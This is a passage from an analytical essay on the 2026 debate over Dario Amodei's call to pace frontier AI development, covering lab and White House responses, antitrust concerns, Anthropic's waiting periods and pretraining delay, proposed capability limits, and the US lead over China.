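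The order of the steps is informative, although Amodei says they need not follow it strictly. A lab that feared only China would insist on the third step before it accepted limits under the second. Amodei was willing to start with the American companies, and he promised that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He expects competition at home to make companies refuse to slow down alone, and he treats the lead over China as a limit on how far they can slow down together.

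Amodei's competitors agreed with him surprisingly quickly. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman wrote that pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised evaluators the same access. Musk replied, "Dario is right". Hassabis gave more cautious support, according to *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (Goertzel, 2026). Employees of the frontier labs also published an open letter on pacing.

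### Washington's answer

Trump rejected the idea the next day, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed "negative forces" for predictions that he said would not come true (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). A day later he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By September 17, neither Altman nor Musk had publicly defended the proposal (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*).

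Trump therefore had two reasons to refuse. One was that a slowdown would help China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes his view of AI as a contest between the two countries. The other reason was that he didn't believe racing was dangerous, so he would probably have opposed a slowdown even without competition from China, though he would have lost his most persuasive argument.

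The labs also needed legal protection, because an agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly looks much like what antitrust law exists to prevent. Labs approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, but the Trump administration called this "moat-digging", meaning that the companies were trying to protect themselves from new competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and an exemption at the same time (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

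These antitrust objections do not depend on China, and the legal risk was real. Nine days after the essay appeared, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) described a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm their paying subscribers. Anyone can file a lawsuit, and public statements of support are not necessarily an agreement, but a company's lawyers would have to take the suit seriously before letting executives meet to discuss limits.

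David Sacks asked why the companies needed government permission at all, arguing that they could simply slow down, according to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall. Each company could do so on its own, since no law obliges a lab to train its next model quickly. In the example, however, a lab that slows down alone gets −2 while its competitor gets 8. Amodei's company had made the same point, saying that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider public discussion it wanted.

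On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page text that Trump called "morally binding", and summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, which partly adopts Amodei's first step, and it leaves room for future laws. Trump was thus willing to endorse safety checks when they did not limit speed. Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility.

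### What the companies have done since

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei outlined the federal law he wants. It would provide for outside testing and a power to block dangerous models, require risk assessments and embedded evaluators at every frontier lab, and cover models that a company uses only internally. He still opposed a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he said authoritarian states must not build AI first.

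The most original proposal is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a lab could use a significantly more capable new model to improve its future models. Unlike a delay to public release, this would slow recursive self-improvement directly. A law requiring it would also protect a lab that complied from American competitors that would otherwise ignore the rule, but it would not bind Chinese labs.

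Without waiting for the law, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period as an experiment and postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident caused the delay and that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches human intentions).

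*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated what these steps would achieve. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and wants a much longer slowdown. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that labs apply the waiting periods throughout rapid self-improvement.

| Step | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
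|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

He puts the effect of the six-week pretraining delay at only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the model's estimate is slightly low. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have turned to later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that employees would probably expose a fake pause.

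Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but only about an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. Anthropic was therefore risking more against its American competitors, and it did so with no promise from them or from Beijing. Fear of China did not prevent a lab from slowing down, at least for a delay of this length.

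On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. He proposed that labs adopt common limits on loss and other measures, with each lab committing not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Labs could make these commitments individually, which may be easier to defend in an antitrust case than a joint agreement.

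Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's own figures, but he thought loss was too narrow a measure. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3, at about 0.876 compared with about 0.902, but in Kaplan's comparison it scores only 137 on Anthropic's index of general capability, while o3 scores 149. A ban on models with a loss below 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Labs could also respond to such a limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

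Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Sharing this data could backfire if the labs never reach an agreement. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks when they know more about each other's abilities, and a lab that sees a competitor catching up may cut its own safety work. But the model leaves out enforced agreements, and labs need shared information to check whether a rival is keeping its promise.

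Anthropic's data show little sign of a slowdown so far. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, identifies three unreleased Anthropic models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest model on sale. Anthropic may have begun training it before Amodei's first essay, and pacing does not require stopping. Still, the company was building its best model yet while asking the industry to slow down.

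Anthropic more or less admits that it is waiting for the other labs. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. Anthropic expects these figures to shift if the labs coordinate on pacing. OpenAI has also made a gesture that looks costly. Altman said in September that it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, and it presented many new products on the day of the accord.

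### Whether the leader is protecting its lead

Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when it asked everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry should not be trusted to police itself. A slowdown could keep the labs in their current order. It could also extend the life of each model, which would help a company that depends so heavily on its newest ones.

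That would give Anthropic a good reason to want a slowdown, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI, which was losing ground, supported one too. The example suggests that both labs could gain. If slowing down froze their positions so that the leader got 7 and the follower 3, both would still do better than the 1 each gets from racing. An agreement that benefits the leader can therefore also be good for its competitor and for safety. Customers might still lose, since they would wait longer for better models, and new companies would find it harder to catch up.

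*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the antitrust request "a ruse" and proposes another way to organise safety talks. That suspicion is reasonable for a broad exemption, which might also let the labs coordinate on matters such as prices. It is weaker for a narrow exemption that covers only training limits, with regulators present at the talks. The proposed waiting period would not need an exemption if Congress imposed it.

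Karpf also objects that voluntary steps barely constrain companies. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent for embedded evaluators, matter because the government can punish a bank. METR can't punish Anthropic, and it had to accept the company's redactions. Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's listing. Amodei's second essay answers part of this criticism by asking for a law that could block models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for the harm they cause, which a company looking only for protection would be unlikely to ask for.

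Goertzel, an AGI researcher, is even harsher and suggests in his title that the slowdown was designed to fail. Anthropic would risk little by making a call that everyone expects to fail, and it would look responsible whatever happened. The six-week delay is evidence against this reading, but only modest evidence if Lifland is right about its effect. A better test would come if Congress took up a law with a long waiting period. Goertzel would look right if Anthropic's lobbyists then tried to shorten that period.

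### How long a slowdown the lead allows

Amodei writes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, so a slowdown of that length could use up the whole lead if China kept its present speed. He therefore wants to slow China too. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Anthropic had also asked for tighter controls in its 2028 scenarios paper.

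The lead may also last longer than it seems because Chinese labs rely partly on distilling American models. Slower American releases would leave them less to copy, at least until they can manage without distillation. In the example, this lowers *p*. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, goes further, arguing that "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If careful development avoids accidents that would set the industry back, slowing down might not shrink the lead at all.

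Lifland thinks that making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, longer than any plausible American lead. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to persuade China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei would coordinate the American companies first and pursue a deal with China while keeping the chip controls. He has also welcomed the US-China hotline for AI incidents.

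How much China matters therefore depends on how long a slowdown must last to make AI development safe. Even a short American lead could be long enough for a 90-day waiting period, and the main obstacles to one are the other American labs and a government that won't make them take part. A five-year pause would need Beijing's cooperation, or a way to stop Chinese labs from catching up, even if every American company wanted to pause.
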